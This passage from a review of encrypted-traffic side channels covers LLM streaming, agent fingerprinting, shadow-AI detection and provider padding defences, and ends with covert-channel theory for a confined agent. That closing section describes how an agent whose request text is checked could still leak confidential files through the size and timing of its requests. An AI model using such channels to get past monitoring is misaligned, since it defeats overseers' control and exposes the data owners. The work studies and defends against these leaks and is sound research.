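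In *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, Dangol (2026) tested this against microservices, the small programs that make up many large web applications. When someone opens a page in an online shop, one program may check the stock, another the price and a third the delivery address. Like agents, microservices call each other in a structured order, but ordinary code determines that order.

The agents in the comparison were official samples for A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different organisations exchange tasks. Dangol combined these agents, which used OpenAI and Gemini models, into nine types of workflow and recorded 270 runs. The microservice data came from a production system at Alibaba, and its categories were the programs that started each chain of calls. Dangol used the same number of categories and traces for both datasets, and the same kinds of classifier and measurements.

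| Part of the trace observed | Agents | Microservices |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| First tenth | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Guessing | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The classifier identified microservice traffic more accurately, and much earlier, than agent traffic. This is strong evidence that agents are not unusually revealing compared with all other software. It does not establish that microservices are generally more revealing, because the categories are not equivalent. In microservices, the program that starts a chain of calls may largely determine what follows, whereas each type of agent workflow included three different combinations of agents. Language models' answers also vary in a way that the output of ordinary code does not. Jeong and colleagues' concern is about how agents compare with people browsing the web, and nobody has made a matched comparison of those two.

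Dangol also found that the classifier could identify which of the 27 combinations of agents was running about as accurately as it could identify the nine types of workflow. When Dangol withheld one combination from training, accuracy on that combination fell to 0.18, close to chance, and the classifier never recognised seven of the nine types. It had learned to recognise particular routines without learning what they had in common. A company that runs the same agent workflow every day is therefore much more exposed than someone who makes a single unusual request to an agent.

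Dangol sees the distinctive risk in who can watch the traffic and what they can do with the information. Microservices usually communicate inside one company's systems, while A2A is meant to connect agents across organisations. Dangol looked up where 1,424 publicly listed agent tool servers were hosted and found that three companies, Cloudflare, Amazon and Google, fronted 75% of them. Some of these companies' services decrypt traffic on a customer's behalf, so the company could read messages directly unless the agents had added another layer of encryption.

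Agents also act quickly and often without human approval, so an observer who recognises a task early might interfere before it finishes. In a closed test with an artificial scarce resource, a rival program used the opening traffic to predict which tasks were valuable. It claimed the resource first in essentially every valuable case, compared with about half by guessing. The test agents' opening traffic differed by design, so the result shows that such interference is possible but not how often it would succeed against real businesses.

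### Finding unsanctioned agents in a company

An employer may want to identify agent traffic to detect agents that employees have installed without approval. These agents can read files and run commands with the employee's permissions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a survey in which 44% of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

Canale and Soulis point out that monitoring a company's network misses traffic from a laptop used elsewhere or from a model running on the laptop itself. Even in the office, monitoring reveals an encrypted connection but not which program opened it. Different services may share a hosting company's addresses, and an agent can reach its model through an intermediary with an unrelated name.

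They therefore built a detector that runs on each Windows computer. They argue that an agent's general behaviour is not distinctive, because other programs, such as tools that download and install software, also connect to remote services and run commands. Someone could write what they call a behavioural twin of any agent, which is the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI.

Their experiment on one workstation supported this. It included 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads, with five repetitions. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin as an agent. The full detector also checked whether the remote service was a known AI provider and looked for installed AI tools and their settings. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

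The detector identified some services from the Windows DNS cache, which kept a name for only one to five minutes. An agent that connected intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. The detector missed agents that ran only briefly or used an undeclared intermediary. The set of test programs was too small to estimate how many false alarms the detector would raise across thousands of office computers.

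The rules that failed were based on programs and connections, so packet sizes and timing might still reveal unapproved agents. A streamed answer from a language model might look different from a software download even when the programs behave alike. But an employer would need a very low false-alarm rate, and the closed-world tests of AgentPrint and the September 2026 benchmark do not measure how often traffic from ordinary office software would resemble an agent's.

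Websites can identify agents more easily than someone watching encrypted traffic can, because they see more. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six web agents with people and conventional web crawlers on a site built for the study with five small tasks. A simple classifier separated all of them with 100% accuracy using four types of information, including mouse movements and request headers, which describe the visitor's browser. Claude's and Gemini's agents had almost identical network settings but used the mouse and keyboard differently.

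A passive observer could see only part of this data, such as the timing of requests and the settings a program offers when it opens an encrypted connection. An employer that decrypts its staff's web traffic could also read the headers. Neither would see most mouse movements, which the site recorded in the browser. The perfect score comes from a small controlled test on a single website, where Kang and colleagues gave every visitor the same instructions. Agents doing different jobs on different sites would vary more, and a software update could change the settings and headers that identified them.

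## What providers deployed and what it covers

Two disclosures prompted most of the known fixes. Weiss and colleagues told vendors about the token-length leak before publishing in March 2024, and McDonald and Bar Or told providers about topic detection in June 2025. After each disclosure, some companies began adding random padding to streamed answers. This padding protects the connection between the provider and the program that requested the answer, but that program often runs on another company's server instead of the user's device.

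### The response in 2024

In Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (14 March 2024), Celso Martinho and Michelle Chen announced random padding for two products that stream answers from language models. Workers AI runs open models for developers, and AI Gateway passes messages between an application and other companies' models. Every customer got the padding automatically, without having to change any software.

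Cloudflare also tried the attack with a test program from the researchers. Its staff reproduced the supplied examples, but Cloudflare reports that accuracy "varied immensely" with other prompts and models. The company published no figures, though its account is consistent with Weiss and colleagues' finding that the attack did much worse on unfamiliar topics. Martinho and Chen add that an eavesdropper cannot check a reconstructed sentence against the real one. They still considered the risk serious enough to fix.

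OpenAI's early defences seem to have covered its chatbot but not its API. Zhang and colleagues' NetEcho paper (October 2025) reports that OpenAI padded the chatbot's traffic but only grouped tokens in the API's. The API was still exposed in 2025. Before OpenAI's next fix, McDonald and Bar Or's attack scored above 97% on all four OpenAI models they tested through the API.

### The response in 2025

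McDonald and Bar Or held back publication until November 2025 to give companies time to respond. Four had made changes by then.

| Date | Provider | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Cloudflare | random-length field called "p" |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | random-length field called "obfuscation" |
| August 2025 | xAI | a fix whose method the researchers do not describe |
| September 2025 | Mistral | field called "p", with a similar effect |
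| October 2025 | Microsoft Azure | "obfuscation" field, copied from OpenAI |

Microsoft called this an "industry-wide response" in its announcement. The paper by McDonald and Bar Or more accurately describes the responses as mixed. Some providers declined to make changes, for reasons the paper does not specify, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups. The researchers do not name the companies in either group.

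McDonald and Bar Or tested 11 services, seven of which are missing from the list of fixes: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. Their absence does not show that all seven refused, because some may have been working on a fix and others may have thought their existing traffic format gave enough protection. The number of companies warned is also unclear, because McDonald and Bar Or write that they notified 28 providers, but 28 is the number of models they tested.

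### How the extra field works

A streaming service usually sends each piece of text in a short record with named fields. The fix adds a field containing a meaningless string whose length varies from message to message. The receiving program ignores this field, so the user sees no difference.

Cloudflare's announcement includes a sample answer about Portugal. Counting the characters in its first four messages shows how the padding hides the length of the text:

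| Text | Characters of text | Characters of padding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "portugal" | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| " is" | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| " a" | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| " southern" | 9 | 2 | 11 |

With padding, the message with " southern" is 20 characters shorter than the one with " a", instead of seven characters longer. An observer can still work out the totals in the last column, but not how much of each total is text.

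The extra field does not change the number of messages or when each one leaves the server. A long answer still produces more traffic than a short one. McDonald and Bar Or suspect that timing and accumulated sizes explain why their classifier remained partly effective against padded traffic.

The amount of protection also depends on how the provider chooses the padding length. OpenAI's documentation describes the padding as a way to "normalize payload sizes", which could suggest making all messages the same size. Microsoft describes OpenAI's field as a random string of variable length, which blurs the sizes without making them equal. OpenAI's description of the setting gives no range for the length, so an outsider would have to measure it. Microsoft says it tested the Azure version and no longer considers the remaining risk practical, but it was assessing its own product.

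### Current documentation

OpenAI's API adds padding to streamed answers by default, according to the November 2026 version of its reference page *Get a model response*. Customers can turn the padding off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. The reference for OpenAI's Ruby library describes the same setting for Chat Completions, an older way of requesting answers that many applications still use.

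Whether turning the padding off is safe for users depends on where the application runs. If a hospital's server calls OpenAI, the setting affects only the connection between the hospital and OpenAI. If a program on a patient's laptop calls OpenAI directly, the setting affects traffic that the patient's internet provider can watch. The developer chooses the setting, and the patient would not normally know about it.

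Azure's documentation is less clear about padding. In March 2026, Microsoft's *Create chat completion* listed a single streaming option, which reports how many tokens a request used, and no padding setting. Azure could still pad every stream without giving customers a choice, as Cloudflare did. An API reference mainly describes what developers can control, so it may not mention an automatic defence.

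The table's evidence for the other providers comes from the researchers' measurements and the disclosure process, and it is about a year old or more.

| Provider | Latest evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API padding on by default; customers can turn it off | November 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | padding announced; no setting listed in the later reference | November 2025 and March 2026 |
| Mistral | padding announced | November 2025 |
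| xAI | fix announced, method not described | November 2025 |
| Anthropic and Google | chatbots padded and batched; APIs batched | October 2025 |
| DeepSeek | chatbot undefended; API sent one to three tokens per packet | October 2025 |
| Amazon | API sent about one or two tokens per message | 2025 |

All dates except Amazon's are publication dates, and the measurements may be older. For the providers below Azure in the table, this evidence does not show what they do in December 2026 or whether customers can turn a defence off.

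McDonald and Bar Or think Google, Anthropic and Alibaba probably adopted batching to reduce the number of network messages or screen updates, rather than as a deliberate defence. McDonald said in the December 2025 interview that Google's Gemini sends about half a sentence at a time. If the purpose is efficiency, a provider might change its batch size without considering privacy.

### Applications that use another company's model

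Many people use a language model through another company's application, such as a legal research tool or a symptom checker. In NetEcho, Zhang and colleagues surveyed dozens of applications and sorted them into seven deployment types.

| Deployment | Examples | Defence on the user's connection |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot offering an open model | DeepSeek, SiliconFlow | none |
| API for an open model | DeepSeek, SiliconFlow | one to three tokens per packet |
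| Large vendor's own chatbot | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | batching and padding |
| Large vendor's API | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | about two tokens per packet |
| Another company's chatbot using a vendor's API | Glass Health, Harvey | none, even if the vendor batches tokens |
| Another company's chatbot using a padded service | applications using Cloudflare | none, even though the service pads |
| API on a self-run server | FastChat | token groups that vary with speculative decoding |

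Zhang and colleagues judged that only the large vendors' own chatbots were fully defended. Their most important finding is that, in the cases in the fifth and sixth rows, a provider's defence does not protect the application's users.

Suppose a clinic builds a symptom checker using a provider that pads its answers. The provider sends each padded message to the clinic's server, which decrypts it and discards the padding. The server then sends the text to the patient's phone over a separate encrypted connection, often one token at a time. Someone on the patient's Wi-Fi network sees only this second connection, where the size of each message again reflects the length of its text.

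The provider's padding still protects the first connection, which matters if someone is watching traffic between data centres. But a café, an employer or a home internet provider can usually watch only the second. Cloudflare's AI Gateway has the same limit. Its padding reaches users whose devices connect directly to the gateway, but not those who connect through an application's server that removes it.

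Zhang and colleagues tested this with a chatbot they built on a GPT model using Next.js, a common framework for websites. Their classifier identified the correct topic out of ten in 92.0% of medical and 89.2% of legal conversations. The classifier was more accurate than on GPT-4o's API because the chatbot split the paired tokens and sent them one by one. In a simulation of a chatbot behind a padded service, accuracy was 91.6% and 89.6%, respectively.

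These results show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is in commercial applications. Zhang and colleagues name Glass Health and Harvey as examples of a deployment type but publish no attack results for either. A company with such a deployment could also add its own padding.

Zhang and colleagues argue that few will, because it means changing the streaming format, and an unfamiliar field could break other software. This obstacle is plausible for an API that thousands of programs use, but less so for an application whose developer controls both the server and the web page. Even for APIs, Cloudflare added its field without requiring customers to change anything, and OpenAI's widely copied format now includes one.

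A bigger obstacle may be that developers do not know about the leak. In the interview, Bar Or recommended that they not stream responses when nobody is waiting for the text, as when a program labels files in the background. For other cases, McDonald suggested sending about ten tokens at a time and adding random padding to each group. He expected users to notice no difference, because current models generate text so quickly.

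### When OpenAI's API gained padding

In the NetEcho paper, submitted on 29 October 2025, Zhang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, only Cloudflare explicitly claimed to pad API traffic. That statement was already out of date, because OpenAI had added its padding field in August.

Their measurements may still have been correct when they made them. They don't say when they collected the traffic, but they used Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025, so at least part of the work took place between April and October. OpenAI made its change during that period. They also list several optional fields that affect message sizes, such as token counts and probabilities, but don't mention an obfuscation field, which suggests that they examined OpenAI's format before August.

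Zhang and colleagues write that they reconstructed traffic patterns from the text of the GPT-4o API's answers while also capturing packets. A pattern calculated from the text would contain no padding even if the real traffic did, so the success of their attack on this API does not settle the date. Their results for it are best treated as a measurement of unpadded traffic, and they do not show how well the attack would work against the padding that is now on by default.

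### Evidence of real-world use

When Cloudflare announced its fix in March 2024, it had seen no malicious use of the attack, only the researchers' own tests. In December 2025, Bar Or warned that someone could already be recording traffic from internet providers to analyse later, but he did not describe a known case.

Neither statement is much evidence of how often anyone uses these attacks. Cloudflare might notice suspicious requests to its own servers, but neither it nor the victim could detect a passive observer. Evidence of such surveillance would more likely come from a leaked document, a court case or a company selling the technique.

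Padding protects only traffic sent after a provider adds it, so conversations recorded before August 2025 remain as exposed as they were then.

### Advice for users

In its announcement, Microsoft advises people concerned about privacy to avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, prefer providers that have added defences and choose services that don't stream responses. It also says the problem is mainly for providers to solve.

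Avoiding public Wi-Fi protects a user from other people on the same network, but their home internet provider can still watch the traffic. A VPN hides the chatbot's address from both the network's other users and the provider, but not from the VPN company. These measures therefore help most against a particular local observer and much less against a government that can compel companies to hand over data.

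Choosing a protected provider is difficult. McDonald and Bar Or do not name the companies that declined. A user of a third-party application also may not know which model it uses or whether the application's own connection has padding, so a provider's published fix is little evidence that the application is protected.

Services that don't stream their answers reveal less information but still reveal some, as Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie showed. Developers can often request unstreamed answers, but a chatbot's users can do so only if the chatbot offers the option.

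McDonald also warned against putting passwords or access keys into prompts, especially in program code. He suggested that token lengths might reduce a billion possible passwords to about a hundred, but he meant this as an illustration and cited no experiment. Because a prompt usually travels in one message, the risk he described arises mainly when the model repeats the password in a streamed answer. The provider also receives prompts in readable form, which is a separate reason to keep passwords out of them.

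## Tests of padding, batching and other defences

A provider can alter the size, timing and number of messages in a streamed answer. Most defences alter only one or two of these, and all of them add traffic or delay.

| Defence | What it hides | What it leaves visible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | exact length of each message | number and timing of messages, rough total size | extra bytes |
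| Fixed-size padding | length of each message | number and timing of messages | more extra bytes |
| Batching | sizes and gaps of single tokens | size and timing of each group | text appears in jumps |
| Packet injection | which messages carry text | real messages mixed with dummies | two to three times the traffic |
| Constant-rate sending | gaps between messages | total duration, and sizes unless padded | extra traffic or delay |
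| No streaming | the whole sequence | total size and waiting time | a blank screen until the answer is complete |

### Three defences against topic detection

McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, batching and packet injection against their money-laundering classifier. Their summary gives results for GPT-4o mini, whose traffic was easy to classify and unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Service | Kind of test | AUPRC without | AUPRC with |
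|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Azure | live traffic | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | OpenAI | simulation | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | OpenAI | simulation | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The padding test used new traffic from Azure, collected in parallel with and without the extra padding field. Part of the leak remained with padding, perhaps because random amounts of padding partly cancel out over a long answer. Without padding, the classifier scored 97.5%, while the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on this model in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the drop within the new collection is more informative than either score alone.

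To simulate batching, the researchers merged every five packets in recorded traffic into one, adding up their sizes and the gaps between them. GPT-4o mini benefited little, and they could not explain why. For most of the other models they tried, groups of five or more removed most of the risk.

Live services that batch their tokens were not always as well protected as the simulation. Alibaba's models sent about 4.4 tokens per message, but the attack still scored 99% against them. One possible reason is that the simulation put exactly five packets in each group, while a live service may send whatever text is ready, so the number of tokens in each group can vary with the content.

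Packet injection adds dummy messages of realistic sizes at random moments, so the real text arrives without delay. In the simulation, its effect varied widely between models. When the attack used only packet sizes, its score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but rose slightly for Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 81.0% to 81.7%. When the attack used only timing, its score fell by no more than eight points for any model.

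Injection doubled or tripled the traffic. The increase is small for one user. An answer of 300 messages at about 105 bytes each is roughly 32 kilobytes, and three times that is still less than a typical photograph. McDonald and Bar Or prefer injection to fixed timing because providers can usually spare bandwidth more easily than speed.

The tests covered each defence separately, so the results do not show how well padding and batching work when combined, as they are in the large vendors' own chatbots.

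### Did padding end the practical risk on Azure?

McDonald and Bar Or judged that Azure's padding had probably ended the practical risk "under current attack techniques", although a classifier with an AUPRC of 92.9% seems very effective. Their judgement is compatible with that score because a high AUPRC on a nearly balanced test set does not guarantee high precision for a rare topic.

The researchers did not publish projected precision for padded traffic, but their projections for unpadded traffic give a rough idea of it. Assuming one target in 10,000 conversations and 20% recall, they projected 100% precision for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, which had an AUPRC of 97.1%. They projected 1.5% precision for GPT-4o mini on Azure, which had an AUPRC of 93.4% in the main experiment. A drop in AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9% could therefore turn an apparently reliable detector into one that is wrong about almost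 every conversation it flags.

This contrast is weaker than it looks. If the test set had about 2,343 background conversations, as the published figures suggest, 1.5% corresponds to three false alarms and 100% to none. Two classifiers with the same underlying false-alarm rate would split three false alarms this unevenly a quarter of the time. The difference is much clearer at 50% recall, where the same calculation gives one false alarm for GPT-4.1 nano and about 30 for GPT-4o mini on Azure. An AUPRC drop this large probably reflects a real loss of precision, but the comparison is between two models rather than between padded and unpadded traffic.

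Suppose an attack on padded traffic has a recall of 20% and raises three false alarms per 2,343 conversations. If an internet provider used it to scan a whole population for a topic that comes up once in 10,000 conversations, about 98% of the flags would be wrong. In a small group where one conversation in a hundred was on the topic, about 61% of the flags would be correct.

The padding test also used only LightGBM, a decision-tree classifier. In the main experiment, BERT scored 93.4% on the same model, while LightGBM scored 91.3%. On another Azure model, all three classifiers improved with more training data. An observer with a better classifier or more data might therefore recover some of what the padding removed. The judgement is reasonable for mass surveillance based on single conversations, but the evidence does not support extending it to surveillance of someone already under suspicion.

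### What it costs to make every token the same size

Random padding leaves some information in the message sizes because a longer token still produces a longer message on average. Fixed-size padding removes this difference by padding every token to the same length. The table shows the reply "See a doctor." with each token padded to 16 characters and 100 bytes of formatting and encryption overhead per message.

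| Token | Characters | Padding added | Message before | Message after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See" | 3 | 13 | 103 bytes | 116 bytes |
| " a" | 2 | 14 | 102 bytes | 116 bytes |
| " doctor" | 7 | 9 | 107 bytes | 116 bytes |
| "." | 1 | 15 | 101 bytes | 116 bytes |
| Total | 13 | 51 | 413 bytes | 464 bytes |

The text takes up nearly five times as much space, but total traffic grows by only 12% because the overhead was already so large. Every token of 1 to 16 characters now produces a 116-byte message, so an observer can no longer use size alone to distinguish this reply from "Call an ambulance." or any other reply of four such tokens. The observer can still see the number of tokens and their timing.

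The server has to split any token longer than the fixed length or send it in a larger message that stands out. This would happen with " responsibilities", which has 17 characters including its leading space, if the model treats it as one token. A higher fixed length would avoid this but add padding to every other token.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed NetEcho, argue that designers should consider padding when they create a streaming format, so that application developers do not have to add an unfamiliar field later.

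### Padding and batching under speculative decoding

Padding every token to 16 characters would not hide the pattern of accepted guesses under speculative decoding, because a packet with five tokens would contain 80 characters and a packet with one token would contain 16.

Wei and colleagues summarise the attack's remaining accuracy on their 50 medical questions as over 50%, against 2% for random guessing, but their detailed results vary widely. At a temperature of 0.3, accuracy was about 80% for BiLD, which uses a smaller model to guess the next words, and 40 to 50% for LADE, which reuses word sequences from earlier output. At a temperature of 1.0, accuracy fell to about 30% for BiLD and 20% for LADE.

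To hide the number of tokens as well, a server must pad every packet to the size of the largest possible group. Wei and colleagues tested this with 1,024-byte packets, along with random padding with different upper limits. The table shows how often they identified the exact question at a temperature of 0.8. REST takes its guesses from a stored collection of text.

| Padding per packet | LADE | REST | BiLD | Growth in text bytes |
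|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% | none |
| Random, up to 6 bytes | 25.6% | 90.4% | 26.8% | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| Random, up to 12 bytes | 13.6% | 75.6% | 11.6% | 2 to 2.8 times |
| Random, up to 24 bytes | 8.4% | 48.0% | 5.2% | 3.1 to 4.6 times |
| Random, up to 48 bytes | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 5.1 to 8.2 times |
| Filled to 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | about 230 times |

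Random padding worked well for LADE and BiLD but left REST quite exposed, because REST's pattern of accepted guesses was more distinct and more stable. A provider therefore needs to know how its own servers generate text before choosing how much padding to use.

The growth figures cover only the text in each packet, so they overstate the effect on total traffic. A 230-fold increase to 1,024 bytes implies that the average packet held about 4.5 bytes of text. With 100 bytes of overhead per packet, total traffic would grow about elevenfold. Random padding of up to 48 bytes adds 24 bytes on average, which would increase total traffic by a little under a quarter with the same overhead.

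Wei and colleagues also tried holding back the output of several runs and sending it together. When they combined 20 runs, accuracy on the exact questions fell to as low as 9.2% for LADE, 52% for REST and 11.2% for BiLD. On reworded questions, it fell from 14% to 5.2% for LADE, from 40% to 17.6% for REST and from 20% to 4% for BiLD. This method adds no padding, but the wait between updates grows in proportion to the number of runs combined. If each run took 50 milliseconds, combining 20 would mean new text appeared once a second.

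Wei and colleagues suggest that a server could instead separate the tokens again and spread them out evenly, but they did not test this. They note that the server would also have to limit the number of packets per run and carry over any surplus tokens, which could delay the answer. Even spacing would also need padding, because GPT-4o's API sent tokens in steady pairs whose lengths still often revealed the topic.

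### Sending at a constant rate

Carlini and Nasr propose a stricter defence against timing attacks. The server sends one message at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one token and keeps the rest for later messages. The gaps between messages then contain no information about which tokens were easy to generate.

Shortening the interval reduces delay but increases traffic. Carlini and Nasr calculated both for a range of intervals, using delays measured on GPT-4o in different languages.

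| Interval | Extra traffic | Extra delay per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 50 to 300% | almost none |
| 80 milliseconds | under 10% | 4 to 13 milliseconds |

They write that this defence would defeat their attacks completely, which follows from the design if the server keeps to the schedule. They report the overhead but do not report repeating the attacks on the defended traffic.

The intervals suit the speed of GPT-4o in 2024. One token every 80 milliseconds is 12.5 tokens per second, so a provider whose model generates 100 tokens per second would need to send eight in each message to keep up. The provider would have to fix that number in advance so that it doesn't vary with the text.

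Constant timing also doesn't hide message sizes. An observer can recognise an empty message unless it is as large as a full one, so the server needs fixed-size padding too. With both defences, the observer sees messages of the same size at regular intervals and can learn only when the answer started and how long it lasted.

### Turning streaming off

Sending the whole answer at once also hides the sequence of tokens, without dummy messages or padding, but the user has to wait for it. At 50 tokens per second, a 300-token answer would leave the screen blank for six seconds. This delay would not matter for a program that sorts files overnight.

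Turning streaming off is only a partial defence. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie found that total size and time can still reveal, for example, the language of a translation. The evidence for topics and kinds of request is less direct. When Pouryousef and colleagues gave their classifier only two measures of a streamed answer's total volume, it identified the kind of request 37.1% of the time, compared with 67.4% with all the response measurements and 16.7% for guessing. This suggests that turning streaming off would remove more than half of the classifier's advantage over guessing, although the test did not include the total waiting time.

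A provider could reduce the remaining leak by rounding every answer up to one of a few standard sizes and releasing it at one of a few standard times. An observer would learn only the size and time chosen, but short answers would use more traffic and take longer.

### Changing the prompt instead of the traffic

Pouryousef and colleagues also tested two changes that do not alter the network format. Surrounding each prompt with extra instructions while preserving its meaning reduced the accuracy of model identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature gave accuracies of 75.0% at 0.3, 88.8% at 0.5 and 80.0% at 1.5. Random guessing among the ten models would be right 10% of the time.

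These figures probably overstate the protection. The classifier was trained on traffic with one kind of prompt and one temperature, so the test measured how poorly it performed in an unfamiliar setting. An observer who knew that users reworded their prompts could train a classifier on similar traffic. The researchers did not test that case, or whether the changes made the answers worse. They also tested only whether the classifier could identify the model, and hiding the model does not necessarily hide the user's topic.

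The researchers discuss padding and batching but did not test either. Another of their results suggests why a defence against one kind of measurement may fail. Their classifier identified the model 95.7% of the time with all the measurements, 95.8% without the packet-size measurements and 95.7% without the timing measurements. The measurements of bursts, which combine size and timing, contained most of the same information. Padding real traffic would change the bursts as well, so it is not equivalent to removing the packet-size measurements. But the result supports the researchers' advice to reshape the traffic as a whole.

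### Delaying answers from a shared cache

A shared cache needs a different defence because the attacker is another customer, who sends guesses and times the replies. Separating customers' caches stops this but wastes computing time. *Mirage*, a system by Yan and Zhang, keeps the cache shared but conceals its time savings from any customer who appears to be guessing.

Mirage counts how many different continuations a customer tries after the same sensitive opening. By default, the first one gets a reply at normal speed. If others follow quickly, Mirage delays their replies so that they look like replies to uncached text. It delays every token by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the rest pile up and arrive in a revealing burst.

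Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three published attacks on three models. The most successful attack recovered its target in 92.4% of cases without a defence, while no attack succeeded in more than 0.4% of cases with Mirage. On one model, a legitimate first request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds to produce its first token, compared with 418 milliseconds during an attack. Delaying every sensitive request would have made legitimate users wait about 417 milliseconds. Under heavy load, Mirage handled about 1.6 times as many requests as a system with separate caches.

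A small timing difference remained. A classifier built to distinguish delayed replies from genuinely slow ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The mathematical guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, Mirage recognises the opening as sensitive and the later tokens reveal nothing beyond what the first one does. Mirage does not protect against an eavesdropper who watches a victim's own answer arrive, and Yan and Zhang exclude leaks through the number of tokens.

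### What theory adds

Testing a defence against one classifier cannot show how well it will work against a better one. This problem has recurred in research on website fingerprinting. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense*, cite a review that re-examined nine defences and found that most failed against adaptive attacks. One of them, WTF-PAD, added dummy traffic in the gaps between bursts, with an overhead of under 60%, but a neural network later defeated it.

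Sending data at a constant rate gives a stronger assurance because it removes the differences that a classifier could learn. BuFLO, an early website defence, did this but more than doubled the traffic. The overhead may be lower for language models, as Carlini and Nasr's figures suggest, because a model produces text fairly steadily, while a web page arrives in irregular bursts.

Differential privacy offers a guarantee between constant-rate sending and unmeasured random noise. It limits how much more likely any observation can be under one secret than under another:

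P(observation | A) ≤ e^ε × P(observation | B) + δ

Here A and B are two possible streams, ε sets the strength of the protection and δ allows for a small chance of failure. NetShaper (2024) applies this protection to network traffic by adjusting sizes and timing at regular intervals. McDonald and Bar Or say its guarantee holds against any adversary and that the balance between privacy and overhead can be adjusted, but they did not test NetShaper on their own traffic.

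The guarantee weakens with repeated observation because the values of ε add up. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero for one interval, an observation can be at most about 1.11 times as likely under A as under B. After 50 intervals, the simplest bound allows a ratio of e^5, or about 148. A long conversation therefore needs much stronger protection in each interval than a short one to get the same overall guarantee.

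Liu and colleagues asked how low leakage can go for a given cost. In their July 2026 paper, they define

R(D) = the smallest I(X;Y) achievable at an average cost of at most D

where X is the secret, such as which website someone visited, and Y is what the observer sees after the defence. I(X;Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that Y reveals about X. The cost D measures how far the defence has to move the distribution of sizes or delays from its original form.

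Suppose two topics are equally common, one with messages of 100 bytes and the other with messages of 110. The size of a single message reveals the topic, which is one bit of information. Padding every shorter message by 10 bytes adds 5 bytes per message on average and reduces the leak to zero. This matches the paper's result that, under mild conditions, eliminating leakage between two equally likely classes takes average padding equal to half the distance between them. Padding only half of the shorter messages adds 2.5 bytes on average and leaves a leak of 0.31 bits, so half the padding removes 69% of the leak. Liu and colleagues prove that the best achievable tradeoff between padding and leakage always has diminishing returns, so the last part of the leak takes the most padding per bit to remove.

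A comparison of three existing defences with the theoretical optimum used delays between packets in Tor traffic from the five most distinguishable pairs among 95 websites. All three defences leaked 0.028 to 0.124 bits more than necessary for their overhead. The test did not include language model traffic, and its measure of overhead is a statistical distance that does not translate directly into bytes sent or seconds waited.

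The same group's September paper helps explain why defences against a single feature fall short. Liu and colleagues divide the total leak exactly into three parts: what sizes reveal, what directions add once sizes are known, and what timing adds once both are known. In their test on Tor traffic, injecting dummy packets reduced the direction part by 63% but left a measurable leak through timing. Sizes and timing probably matter more than direction in a streamed answer, because nearly all the text travels one way.

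The July paper's most important assumption is that the defence treats each observation independently and each observation has a freshly drawn secret. A conversation usually stays on one topic for many messages, so an observer can accumulate evidence about the same secret. If each message leaked 0.01 bits, 300 messages could reveal up to 3 bits, enough in principle to identify one of eight equally likely topics.

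## Covert channel theory and the contained agent

Liu and colleagues' limits on leakage apply to secrets that escape by accident, but the problem changes when the program producing the traffic cooperates with the observer. Suppose a company runs an agent on confidential files, lets it send requests only to a few approved services, and checks the text of every request. The agent can't send a file openly, but each request still has a size and a time. Since the 1970s, computer security researchers have asked whether a program in this position could still pass information out, and they have usually concluded that it could, at some rate, unless someone accepts the tradeoffs needed to prevent it.

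### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, described a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The program needs the data to do its job, but the customer doesn't want it to pass them to its owner. If the program gives wrong results, the customer at least has evidence for a complaint. A leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three categories:

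- Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can later read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program is supposed to produce. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, for example, and the program could hide information in the amount.
- Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. A program that works the computer harder at some moments than others slows down its neighbours, and one of them could measure this.

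In these terms, the text of an agent's request is a legitimate channel, while its timing is a covert one. Millen explains in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers later came to call both storage and timing channels covert, and used "information hiding" for messages concealed in permitted content.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. He dismissed this as "quite impractical", because even ordinary use of a shared disk or processor can reveal something. His alternative was masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, a legitimate channel, the customer could calculate the amount from a published price list, and the owner could accept it or refuse the job. For covert channels, the operating system would have to make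 the program follow a pattern of activity specified by the customer, even if this slowed it down. Lampson expected this to be inefficient, so he also suggested allowing some leakage but limiting its rate. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### How much a channel can carry

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) defines a channel's capacity as its "maximum possible error-free information rate in bits per second". In the notation of information theory,

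C = the largest possible I(X;Y)

where X is what the sender puts in, Y is what the receiver observes, and the sender may choose the inputs in whatever way works best.

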